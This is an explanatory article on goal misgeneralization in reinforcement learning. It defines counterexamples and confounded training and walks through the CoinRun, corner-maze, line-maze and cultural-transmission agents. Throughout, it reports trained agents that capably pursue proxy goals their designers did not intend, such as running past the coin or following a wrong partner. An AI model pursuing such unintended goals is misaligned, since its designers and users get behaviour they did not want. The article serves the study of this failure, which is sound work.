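# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning: which known examples had counterexamples in training?

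## What is goal misgeneralization, and what is a counterexample?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still found its way through the maze, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes this experiment and several like it, which were the first demonstrations of the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) supplied the name in *Goal Misgeneralization* and added cases from other kinds of systems, including language models.

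In the mouse's training mazes, going to the cheese meant going to the corner, so training could not distinguish the two goals. Other agents have learned a wrong goal even though a few of their training situations did distinguish it from the right one. Such a situation is a counterexample, and the known cases differ in whether training included any.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as an image of the screen, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and a reward function written by the designers assigns a number to what happened. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. In all the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward of an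 episode is the return. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because a reward t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high returns more likely.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) use a simple set-up. Their agent sees a picture of an 8-by-8 maze containing an object, such as a red cross, and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cross gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the cross. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the cross in ten moves has a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while one that never reaches it has a return of −20. Training lasts 3 million steps, with a new maze in every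 episode.

A program can generate any number of such mazes. Each maze, with its layout and placed objects, is called a level. Designers use varied levels because agents trained on too narrow a set tend to memorize sequences of moves and then fail on any other level. Designers draw the training levels from some distribution, but the levels an agent meets later, in testing or in use, may come from a different one. The difference can be very small, as in the mouse's case, where only the position of the cheese changed.

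The designers tell the agent what they want only through the rewards it receives in its training levels. If those rewards fit more than one goal, the designers have not told the agent which one they want.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent trained on one reward function and then placed in a changed environment. It occurs if the agent gets low reward there because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward function. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes through a test level. The first assumes that something with a goal produced the path, and averages over many candidate goals. The second assumes that a "device", a fixed rule with no goal, produced it, and averages over many such rules. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if the test reward is low and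 the observed paths are more probable on average under the first explanation than under the second.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid where the goal had always occupied the same cell in training. One policy reliably walked to the old cell after the goal had moved, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it had a goal. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. Its probability was 0.07. The method can therefore separate the two kinds of failure when the calculation is feasible. It is intractable in large environments, so for their video-game experiments they instead propose a plausible goal, such as reaching the corner, and show that it fits the agent's behavior.

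Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, including one that never had a reward function. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, by a prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

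The second definition adds the capability clause, which can change whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the moved cheese is behind a kind of door the mouse never learned to open, and the mouse goes to the corner. This counts under the first definition, because the mouse moves capably, earns little reward and seems to be pursuing something else. It counts under the second only if the mouse could quickly learn to open the door, because otherwise it could not have got the cheese whatever its goal was. The two definitions should agree in most of the maze and platform games, since an agent that can reach one corner of a maze can generally reach the rest of it. Both definitions are based on behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

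### Incompetence and bad rewards

An agent can also fail at test because it can no longer act competently, and Shah and colleagues show how this differs from goal misgeneralization. Their agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training, a partner bot often walks the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of competence. When they instead swapped the partner for an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its past reward. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent's competence made the outcome worse, which is the main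 reason safety researchers treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem.

Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent learns to do it. If the mouse's designers had rewarded it for reaching the top right corner, a mouse that always went there would have received full reward in every maze, and the fault would have been in the reward. Langosco and colleagues note that the two can be told apart by the training reward, because behaviour that exploits a misspecified reward scores high on it, while behaviour that results from goal misgeneralization scores low. Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization to gaps in the feedback. Every reward the agent received was correct, but more than one goal fitted them all.

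### When two goals part

The intended goal is what the designers want and what the training reward correctly rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it at test. They call both conditions weak because almost any realistic task meets them. But "correlates" covers two rather different situations, which a toy example can illustrate.

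A delivery robot earns 1 for stopping on a mat and 0 for stopping anywhere else. In level A the mat lies in front of the door. In level B it lies against the far wall. Compare a robot that heads for the mat with one that heads for the door, and ignore discounting:

| | Heads for the mat (intended goal) | Heads for the door (proxy goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Return in level A | 1 | 1 |
| Return in level B | 1 | 0 |
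| Average over 1,000 training levels, all like A | 1 | 1 |
| Average over 1,000 training levels, 20 of them like B | 1 | 0.98 |

Level B is a counterexample because pursuing the proxy goal there earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. If every training level resembles A, training is fully confounded, and the robot first encounters a level like B during testing. If most resemble A and a few resemble B, training is partly confounded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison of the two goals' rewards into a formal test that classifies each level individually.

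This classification always applies to a pair of goals. Level B separates "go to the mat" from "go to the door", but if every mat is red, it doesn't separate "go to the mat" from "go to the red thing". The same training can therefore be partly confounded for one pair and fully confounded for another. The classification also describes only the training, not what the agent learned. A robot that has only seen levels like A may still learn to go to the mat, by luck or because mats are easy to recognize.

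Researchers have studied the same division for longer in image classification. A spurious correlation is a link between some feature and the correct label that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice its flaw. The correlation was complete, since every wolf in the 20 training photographs stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The correlation is partial in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Most of its waterbirds appear over water and most of its landbirds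 over land, but the 4,795 training images include 56 waterbirds on land and, by the count in *Mind the GAP* (2024), 184 landbirds on water. About 5% of the images break the pattern. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measure this with a "spurious ratio", the share of data on which the spurious rule and the true rule give the same answer. The ratio is 1 for the wolf and husky training photographs and about 0.95 for Waterbirds.

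### Why the difference matters

In fully confounded training, the reward contains no evidence against the proxy. The door-seeking robot never loses reward by pursuing the door, and more levels like A would not change that. Which goal it learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to learn one solution over others that fit the training equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, a training method with no bias between equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how likely this is. Real training methods do have biases, which can favour either goal.

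Partly confounded training contains evidence against the wrong goal, but not much. The door-seeking robot loses only 0.02 on average, so a training process that ends slightly short of the best possible policy may leave it seeking doors. A learner can also fit the exceptions without learning the rule they point to, as Sagawa and colleagues' standard network evidently did. It classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and scored 97.3% on test images overall, but it scored 60.0% on its worst group of test images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer experiments, where accuracy on the exceptional groups was often perfect in training and consistently poor afterwards.

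Still, a training method can make use of even a few counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues trained another network to minimize its loss on whichever group it was doing worst on, and stopped training early. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds test images rose to 86.0%. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, then removed the counterexamples from the training images, so that a classifier could label every one correctly from the background alone. They tested Sagawa and colleagues' method, and others designed for partial correlations, on this version of Waterbirds and on two other datasets altered in the same way. The methods did poorly, and in some settings their accuracy on the worst group was lower than random guessing would give.

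## How can we tell whether training contained a counterexample?

To find out whether a training set contains counterexamples, we have to compare the two goals in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues specify what to compare and define a measure of how common counterexamples are.

### Classifying a level

The definitions treat a goal as a reward function, so the intended goal and the proxy goal are two ways of scoring the same behaviour. Let V(π, θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and let V′(π, θ) be its average return there under the proxy goal. The agent never receives V′ in training. We use it only to work out what an agent that pursued the proxy would do.

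Each goal has its own best policies in a level, and often more than one, because a mouse can reach the same square by several equally short paths. Let B(θ) be the set of policies with the highest V, and B′(θ) the set with the highest V′. A level is non-distinguishing if every best policy for the proxy goal is also a best policy for the intended goal:

B′(θ) ⊆ B(θ)

An agent can pursue the proxy perfectly in such a level without losing any reward. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one best policy for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than C:

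V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C, for some π in B′(θ)

The shortfall is the policy's regret in that level, and C is a threshold of zero or more. At C = 0, any shortfall counts, and every level belongs to exactly one of the two classes.

A larger C stops levels from counting as distinguishing when the proxy lowers the return only slightly. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching some cheese five steps away, but a mouse following the proxy goes to the corner first and reaches the cheese after fifteen steps. If the discount is 0.999 per step, a reward that arrives on step d is worth 0.999^(d−1), so the direct route has a return of 0.996 and the detour a return of 0.986. The level is distinguishing at C = 0 because the detour lowers the return by 0.01. At C = 0.1 it belongs to neither class, since that loss is too small for the level to be distinguishing, but the detour is not optimal, so the level isn't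 non-distinguishing either. Small delays like this are one reason why Abdel Sadek and colleagues could classify the levels of one of their games, keys and chests, only approximately.

Two more symbols describe whole collections of levels. Alpha (α) is the probability that a training level is C-distinguishing, and beta (β) is the same probability for a deployment level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider cases where α is smaller than β and all the remaining levels are non-distinguishing. Fully confounded training has α = 0. The delivery robot trained on 1,000 levels, 20 of them like B, had α = 0.02. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the goals then rarely conflict in training but almost always do in deployment. An agent that pursues the proxy in the worst way for the true goal then loses more than β × C on average in deployment. If returns lie between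 0 and 1, it loses at most α on average in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this bound to prove that rare counterexamples may not prevent goal misgeneralization.

### Why the test is one-sided

Training contained a counterexample if an agent that pursues the proxy goal would lose reward there. The classification therefore depends only on the best policies for the proxy, and policies that serve the intended goal but fail the proxy don't affect it.

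Suppose the cheese is the intended goal in a maze and the corner is the proxy. If walls seal off the cheese but not the corner, no policy can earn anything from the cheese, so a mouse that runs to the corner loses nothing. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, even though the goals differ there, since some policies are better than others at reaching the corner while all are equally good at getting the cheese. If walls seal off only the corner, all policies are equally good at reaching it, including one that ignores the cheese and loses the whole reward, so the level is distinguishing. If the corner were the intended goal and the cheese the proxy, the first level would be distinguishing and the second would not.

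In their proof, Friedl and colleagues use a symmetric condition, which is that both goals have the same best policies throughout training. Training that meets this condition contains no counterexamples. But the maze with the sealed-off cheese fails the condition and still contains no evidence against the corner goal, so the one-sided test is better for sorting cases by whether they had counterexamples.

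### A worked maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the test to their own version of the cheese maze. The maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse can see all of it. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 128 steps. The proxy goal gives 1 for reaching the top left corner for the first time. With a discount of 0.999, four placements of the cheese come out as follows:

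| Position of the cheese | Best return for a cheese-seeker | Lowest return for a perfect corner-seeker | Class at C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner, 12 steps away | 0.989 | 0.989 | Non-distinguishing |
| In the open, 5 steps away | 0.996 | 0 | Distinguishing |
| Behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |
| 5 steps away, blocking the only path to the corner | 0.996 | 0 | Distinguishing |

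When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other.

When the cheese is in the open, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there until time runs out gets no reward, and its regret is 0.996. The distance to the cheese has little effect on the regret. No shortest path in a grid of this size is longer than 128 steps, and at that distance the regret would still be about 0.88. Every level with reachable cheese outside the corner is therefore distinguishing for any C below 0.88.

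However, the corner goal gives no further reward once the mouse has reached the corner, so a mouse that then wanders pursues that goal as well as one that stays put. If the wandering mouse happens to reach the cheese on step 25, its return is 0.976 and it loses only 0.02. The same level therefore provides strong evidence against one perfect corner-seeker and very little against another, which is why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

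The blocked path shows that a level can be classified as distinguishing and still reinforce corner-seeking. The episode ends when the mouse touches the cheese, so the mouse can never get past it to the corner. Since no policy can earn the corner reward, a mouse that sits still does as well on that reward as any other. That mouse earns 0, so the level counts as distinguishing. But a network that has learned to head for the corner would probably not sit still. It would set off towards the corner, collect the cheese on the way and receive the full 0.996, which would reinforce corner-seeking.

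It also matters that this mouse can see the cheese. If it couldn't, and the cheese were in the corner in 98% of levels, checking the corner first would usually be the best way to find it. A mouse that did so and then searched elsewhere would be pursuing the intended goal, even though it would take longer than necessary in the other 2% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theory to agents with a limited view by allowing for regret that no policy with the same view could avoid. A level is a useful counterexample only if the agent could have recognized in time that it should act differently there.

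### Rewards that no situation separates

A similar problem was already known in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an optimal agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why the observer may be unable to identify a single reward function.

Representational unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, an agent whose four squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 always behaves like one whose squares are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The values differ only in zero point and scale, so we don't need to tell the two agents apart. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious because the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in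 another environment.

Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. The observer cannot tell which is true from the original maze. In a maze with different walls, the observer can see from the agent's path that it does value y. In a third maze, the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away.

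They also measured how accurately the squares' values can be estimated from a single maze. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Of the many single-maze estimates they tried, even the best was off by more than 5 on at least one square. An experimenter who can change the environment freely does far better, because the number of experiments needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

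Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, when an agent meets the situations that separate its goal from the intended one only at test time. Fully confounded training is one such case. A counterexample would separate the two goals, as Amin and Singh's new maze does. Some pairs of goals, such as "one point for the cheese" and "ten points for the cheese", have no counterexample in any maze, but they can be left aside because an agent that learned either would behave in the same way.

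The analogy with Amin and Singh's observer fails when training contains counterexamples. The observer keeps only reward functions that fit every observation, so a single maze can permanently rule one out. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy to increase its average return, and a rare counterexample barely changes that average.

### The label depends on the pair of goals

As with the delivery robot's red mats, the answer depends on which two goals are compared, and Shah and colleagues invented an example that makes this concrete. A traveller, Alice, wants few stops above all, and she also wants low prices and no night flights. A software assistant learns her preferences by searching for weights on these three features that reproduce two of her past choices:

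| | Alice's choice | Other flights on offer |
|---|---|---|
| First list | Non-stop, night, price 7 | One stop, night, price 4; one stop, day, price 8 |
| Second list | Non-stop, night, price 8 | One stop, night, price 5; one stop, day, price 7 |

The assistant learns weights that favour few stops, high prices and night flights. It predicts both of Alice's choices correctly, because each list contained only one non-stop flight and both its weights and Alice's emphasise stops most. The two lists therefore contain no counterexample to the assistant's goal, but both are counterexamples to the goal "book the cheapest flight", since Alice passed over the cheapest flight each time. A third list with two non-stop day flights at different prices would distinguish her goal from the assistant's.

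In the simplest mazes of Brown and Young, the only object is the goal, such as a red cross, so the reward doesn't distinguish "go to the red cross" from "go to any cross", "go to anything red" or "go to any object". Some of their other mazes add a distractor, an object of a different colour or shape that has no effect on the reward. If the distractor is a blue cross, an agent that heads for the nearest cross or the nearest object will sometimes lose reward, but one that heads for anything red will not. Training then contains counterexamples to "go to any cross" and "go to any object", but not to "go to anything red". Brown and Young later tested their agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and they note that the training objective did not constrain the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects.

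No designer can provide counterexamples for every pair of goals because, as Shah and colleagues point out, many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. They imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same action every time, and led to different actions only when she began to prefer video calls. Their other examples of fixed features are the absence of a major world war and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

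Their point supports a general argument. For any feature that never changed in training, we can define a proxy goal that matches the intended goal while the feature stays the same and requires something else when it changes. The same policies are then optimal for both goals in every training level. So training lacks counterexamples for some pair of goals unless it covers every kind of situation the agent could meet. Calling an environment fully confounded is therefore almost uninformative unless we specify the pair of goals.

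Most goals built this way seem absurd, and nothing suggests that an agent would learn "get the cheese, except on Mars". But "book a restaurant" is not absurd, and it is arguably simpler than the goal the designers had in mind. Training needs counterexamples to the proxies that an agent might plausibly learn, and the classification of levels doesn't identify those proxies. The known cases also don't show how often a fixed feature leads to goal misgeneralization, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. Shah and colleagues suggest varying the fixed features one at a time at test and counting how many lead to the failure.

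Researchers usually name the proxy only after they have seen an agent fail. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent in a platform game that ran past a coin to the end of the level. They proposed "move right" as the proxy but acknowledged that "go to the wall at the end" might also fit, and they needed further experiments to decide between the two. The choice can affect how a case is sorted, because the same training may contain counterexamples to one candidate and not the other. Naming proxies after failures also means that the known pairs of goal and proxy come mostly from failures that someone noticed. A training set may lack counterexamples for many other pairs that nobody has had a reason to examine.

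### How to sort a case

With these definitions, sorting a known case takes five steps.

1. **Name the pair.** Describe both goals precisely enough to score any episode by either one. "Go to the corner" is too vague, because a mouse that wanders off after reaching the corner satisfies a goal that pays once for arriving but not a goal that pays for every step spent there.

2. **Compare the best policies level by level.** In a small maze, a shortest-path calculation is enough. In larger environments a simple rule can stand in for the full comparison. Abdel Sadek and colleagues just checked whether the cheese was outside the corner, which misclassifies levels where the cheese is out of reach.

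3. **Measure the cost.** Work out how much reward a proxy-seeker loses in the levels where the goals differ, both for the most costly of the proxy's best policies and for the behaviour an agent is likely to learn. Use the reward that the agent actually received. If the designers' reward was wrong in those unusual levels, the agent may have lost nothing by pursuing the proxy.

4. **Estimate the share.** The program that generates the levels may give α directly, though the true figure can be a little lower. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated distinguishing levels by placing the cheese at random, about one in 169 had it in the corner anyway, and in some others walls cut it off. If the program isn't available, a sample of levels can give an estimate, but a sample without counterexamples doesn't prove that α is zero. Finding none in 1,000 random levels is compatible with a share of up to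 about 0.3%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' shorter training runs used roughly 1.5 million levels, so a share of 0.3% would have meant more than 4,000 counterexamples.

5. **Check what the agent experienced.** A level may contain a conflict between the goals that the agent never reaches, because it fails early or the episode ends first. Even when the agent does lose reward, it may not find out what would have earned more. A mouse that always goes straight to the corner gets 0 when the cheese is elsewhere, and unless it sometimes strays and finds the cheese, training has no successful episode to reinforce.

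## Which examples had no counterexample in training?

In four of the best-known reinforcement-learning cases, no training level distinguished between the two goals that researchers usually discuss. Each case had a feature that stayed the same in every training level, and the two goals required different behaviour only after experimenters changed that feature.

| Case | Intended goal | Proxy goal | What training never included |
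|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Reach the right-hand end | A coin anywhere else |
| Corner maze | Get the cheese | Reach the top right corner | Cheese anywhere else |
| Line maze | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | A line of another colour, or a yellow object of another shape |
| Cultural transmission | Visit the spheres in the right order | Visit them in the partner's order | A partner with a wrong order |

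Langosco and colleagues ran the coin, cheese and line experiments with games from Procgen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels. Procgen is designed to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. In all three experiments, the agent saw only the screen's pixels and had no memory of earlier frames. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and behaved consistently across runs with different random seeds.

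### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin is at the right end, next to a wall, and touching it ends the episode.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and saw the same behavior. In their published videos, the agent passes the coin, reaches the end, and gets no reward when the episode runs out of time.

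The proxy goal used here to classify the training levels gives a single reward for reaching the spot in front of the right-hand wall. The coin is on that spot, so every optimal policy for the proxy collects the coin as quickly as possible and has zero regret. This holds in all 100,000 levels, despite their different platforms and enemies, so α is 0. The exact wording of the proxy doesn't change the result, since "move right" and "go to the wall" also lead to zero regret in training. A later test with a wall that the agent could walk through gave more support to "move right".

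Ending the episode at the coin also limits what the agent can learn. An agent that reaches the end of a training level receives a reward of 10 and starts again in another level, so it is never at the end without a coin and never learns that reaching the end alone gives no reward. The training method includes a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible.

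Letting the episode continue after the agent took the coin would not have supplied a counterexample, though. The agent would have learned that reaching the empty end of the level gives no reward, but only after taking the coin, when no reward was left to collect.

More levels of the same kind would not have helped. In their replication, Shah and colleagues trained on almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent also learned to go to the end of the level. Both teams found that the failure became much rarer when some training levels had the coin in other places.

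The confound is part of CoinRun's default design, which puts the coin at the right-hand end of both training levels and new levels. An agent can therefore do very well on levels it has never seen, which is what Procgen was meant to measure, without having learned to look for coins.

### Two checks with an invisible coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may lie on its route. Both teams used an invisible coin to measure how often this happens, which we need to know to interpret the results.

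Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level in test episodes, and compared this with the rate for a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Even when the coin had always been at the end in training, the agent missed it somewhat less often than that policy did. Taken at face value, this means the visible coin attracted the agent a little.

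Shah and colleagues tested their agent with the coin visible and with the coin invisible. It earned nearly the same average reward in both cases, over ten training runs each tested on 1,000 episodes. They concluded that the agent was not attracted to coins and collected them only by running into them on its way to the end of the level.

The two results are closer than they look because the teams measured different things. Langosco and colleagues' count falls if the agent collects more coins, but also if a coin in an unfamiliar place makes the agent get stuck or killed before it reaches the end. Average reward rises only when the agent collects more coins. The agents also differed in memory, training algorithm and the number of levels they trained on. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

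CoinRun's classification stays the same whichever result is closer to the truth. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so an agent that mainly pursued the end but was also slightly drawn to coins would get full reward in every level, just as an agent that pursued only one of them would. A slight attraction to the coin is therefore not evidence of a hidden counterexample.

### Cheese in the corner

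The mouse that ran to the corner comes from Maze, another Procgen game. The ordinary game puts the cheese at a random spot. Unlike in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues created the confound themselves, by changing the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top right corner. They used the ordinary game as the test.

The cheese was always in the corner during training, so the shortest path to the cheese was also the shortest path to the corner. Training therefore had no counterexample. In testing, a corner-seeking mouse will sometimes get the cheese by accident. The game generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares, and the cheese may lie on the mouse's route to the corner. An occasional success is thus weak evidence that a mouse is seeking the cheese.

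Langosco and colleagues took the idea from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who proposed a similar experiment in 2019. In Hubinger's version, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where there is a green arrow. The experimenter then puts the agent in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The intended goal is still the end of the maze, so an agent that goes to the arrow has learned the wrong goal.

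In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the object is the intended goal and the place is the proxy, the reverse of Hubinger's. An agent that always prefers places to objects would pass Hubinger's test and fail theirs, although its training would look much the same in both. You can't tell from the training rewards in either maze which goal the designer intended.

Hubinger also anticipated the objection that if experimenters construct two rewards that agree exactly throughout training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. This objection applies to the corner maze. The maze shows that a mouse can still navigate well while heading for the wrong place, and that this training method tends to favour the corner over the cheese. But it provides little evidence about how often such a perfect correlation would arise in a task that nobody had designed to contain one. CoinRun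 provides somewhat better evidence, since the game already had its coin at the end.

### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent learned to go to a place instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where the goal, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random position, so no particular place marked the goal. At test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each at a random position. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This figure excludes trials in which the agent could reach the gem only by passing through the red line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

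In training, the line was always yellow and nothing else in the maze was a goal. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow object" therefore meant going to the same square in every level, and the same policies were best for both. Training contained no counterexample, whichever goal we treat as the proxy.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the original code and set-up more closely. Reaching the line gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 500 steps. The mazes range from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25 squares, and their background textures vary. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. They noticed that shrinking the image made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly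 from the yellow of the line.

So the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. An agent with no preference between the two objects would go to whichever one it could see, and would be equally likely to reach either one first if it could see both or neither. If the visibility of each object is independent of the other's, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. This agent would then end up at the gem in 20 + 40 + 0 + 5 = 65% of mazes. The actual figure was 89%, so visibility probably explains some of the result but not all of it.

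Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without these differences, and the first agent they trained there also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. After training over 1,000 agents, they found that changing only the random seed could change this preference.

### Is the gem the wrong goal?

The coin and cheese agents clearly failed. One was rewarded for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the cheese, and their reward functions were the same at test as in training. The coin and the cheese were still there, but the agents went elsewhere. We can tell that the designers didn't want this without asking them anything further.

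The line maze is different because the rewarded object is missing at test. If the reward function rewards only yellow lines, neither a yellow gem nor a red line earns anything. No policy can then earn any reward, so the agent loses none by going to the gem. Going to the gem is a mistake only if the designer would have extended the reward to red lines and not to yellow gems. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines rather than gems, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attach the same condition. If the designer wanted yellow objects, the agent chose correctly in 89% of the same 102 trials.

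The goal in this experiment is therefore better described as undecided than as wrong. The agent had to choose between lines and yellow things, which had always appeared together, and nobody had decided in advance which feature was the intended goal. The experiment still belongs with the fully confounded cases, because the training levels contain no evidence for either feature over the other, whichever the designer prefers.

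The distinction has some practical use, since designers often have a view about objects they never showed the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car that learned about yellow school buses might behave differently around red ones. A car that ignored the red buses would have a goal its designers obviously didn't want, even if they never thought about red buses during training.

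### A partner who was always right

The agent that followed the anti-expert was built for a different purpose. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could watch another player do a task and then do it alone. They named it MEDAL-ADR, after the components of its training.

Its task takes place in a simulated landscape with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. A hidden circular order determines which visits earn reward, and the agent may follow it in either direction. The first sphere the agent enters always gives +1. After that, each correct next sphere gives +1 and each wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the sphere it has just entered were its first. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

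In training, a scripted partner bot made its visits in the correct order. The agent received rewards only for its own visits, not for following the partner, although an additional training signal taught its network to track the partner's position. The partner also disappeared and reappeared at random during episodes, a technique that Bhoopchand and colleagues call expert dropout. Because the agent could not rely on having a partner to follow, it had to remember the order. The agent learned to copy the partner faithfully. In 1,000 trials where the partner demonstrated one of the two correct directions, all of the agent's complete correct circuits went in the partner's direction.

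Shah and colleagues ran their anti-expert test in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres and a partner that never disappeared, with 100 trials for each kind of partner. Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows the expert through ten spheres scores 10. The anti-expert always goes to a wrong next sphere, so an agent that follows it through ten spheres gets +1 for the first and −1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8.

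Bhoopchand and colleagues had also seen the problem. They recorded an episode in which the partner demonstrated a wrong order and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the wrong order alone. An earlier version of their paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes an episode in which the partner followed the right order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent switched too, although it had by then spent half the episode collecting rewards on the right order, and other tests showed that it could remember such an order after the partner had gone. These are single episodes, but they fit what Shah and colleagues found over 100 trials.

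### Why dropout and visible rewards didn't help

Two features of this training did not separate the intended goal from the proxy, though at first they seem to provide plenty of counterexamples. The partner was often missing, so an agent whose only goal was to follow it would not have known where to go. The agent could also observe its own rewards, so it could directly tell a good order from a bad one. To explain why neither feature separated the goals, we have to state the proxy precisely.

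If the proxy is "stay close to the partner, and do nothing when it is gone", training did contain counterexamples. An agent with this goal loses reward whenever the partner disappears, and this loss pushed the real agent to memorize. The agent also loses a smaller amount while the partner is visible. The partner, a bot, walks through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge is enough, so an agent that stays right behind it is slightly slower than it could be. In one of Bhoopchand and colleagues' simpler experiments, with a small empty world, the agent eventually stopped depending on the partner. It worked out the order of the spheres by trial and error and then scored higher than the partner.

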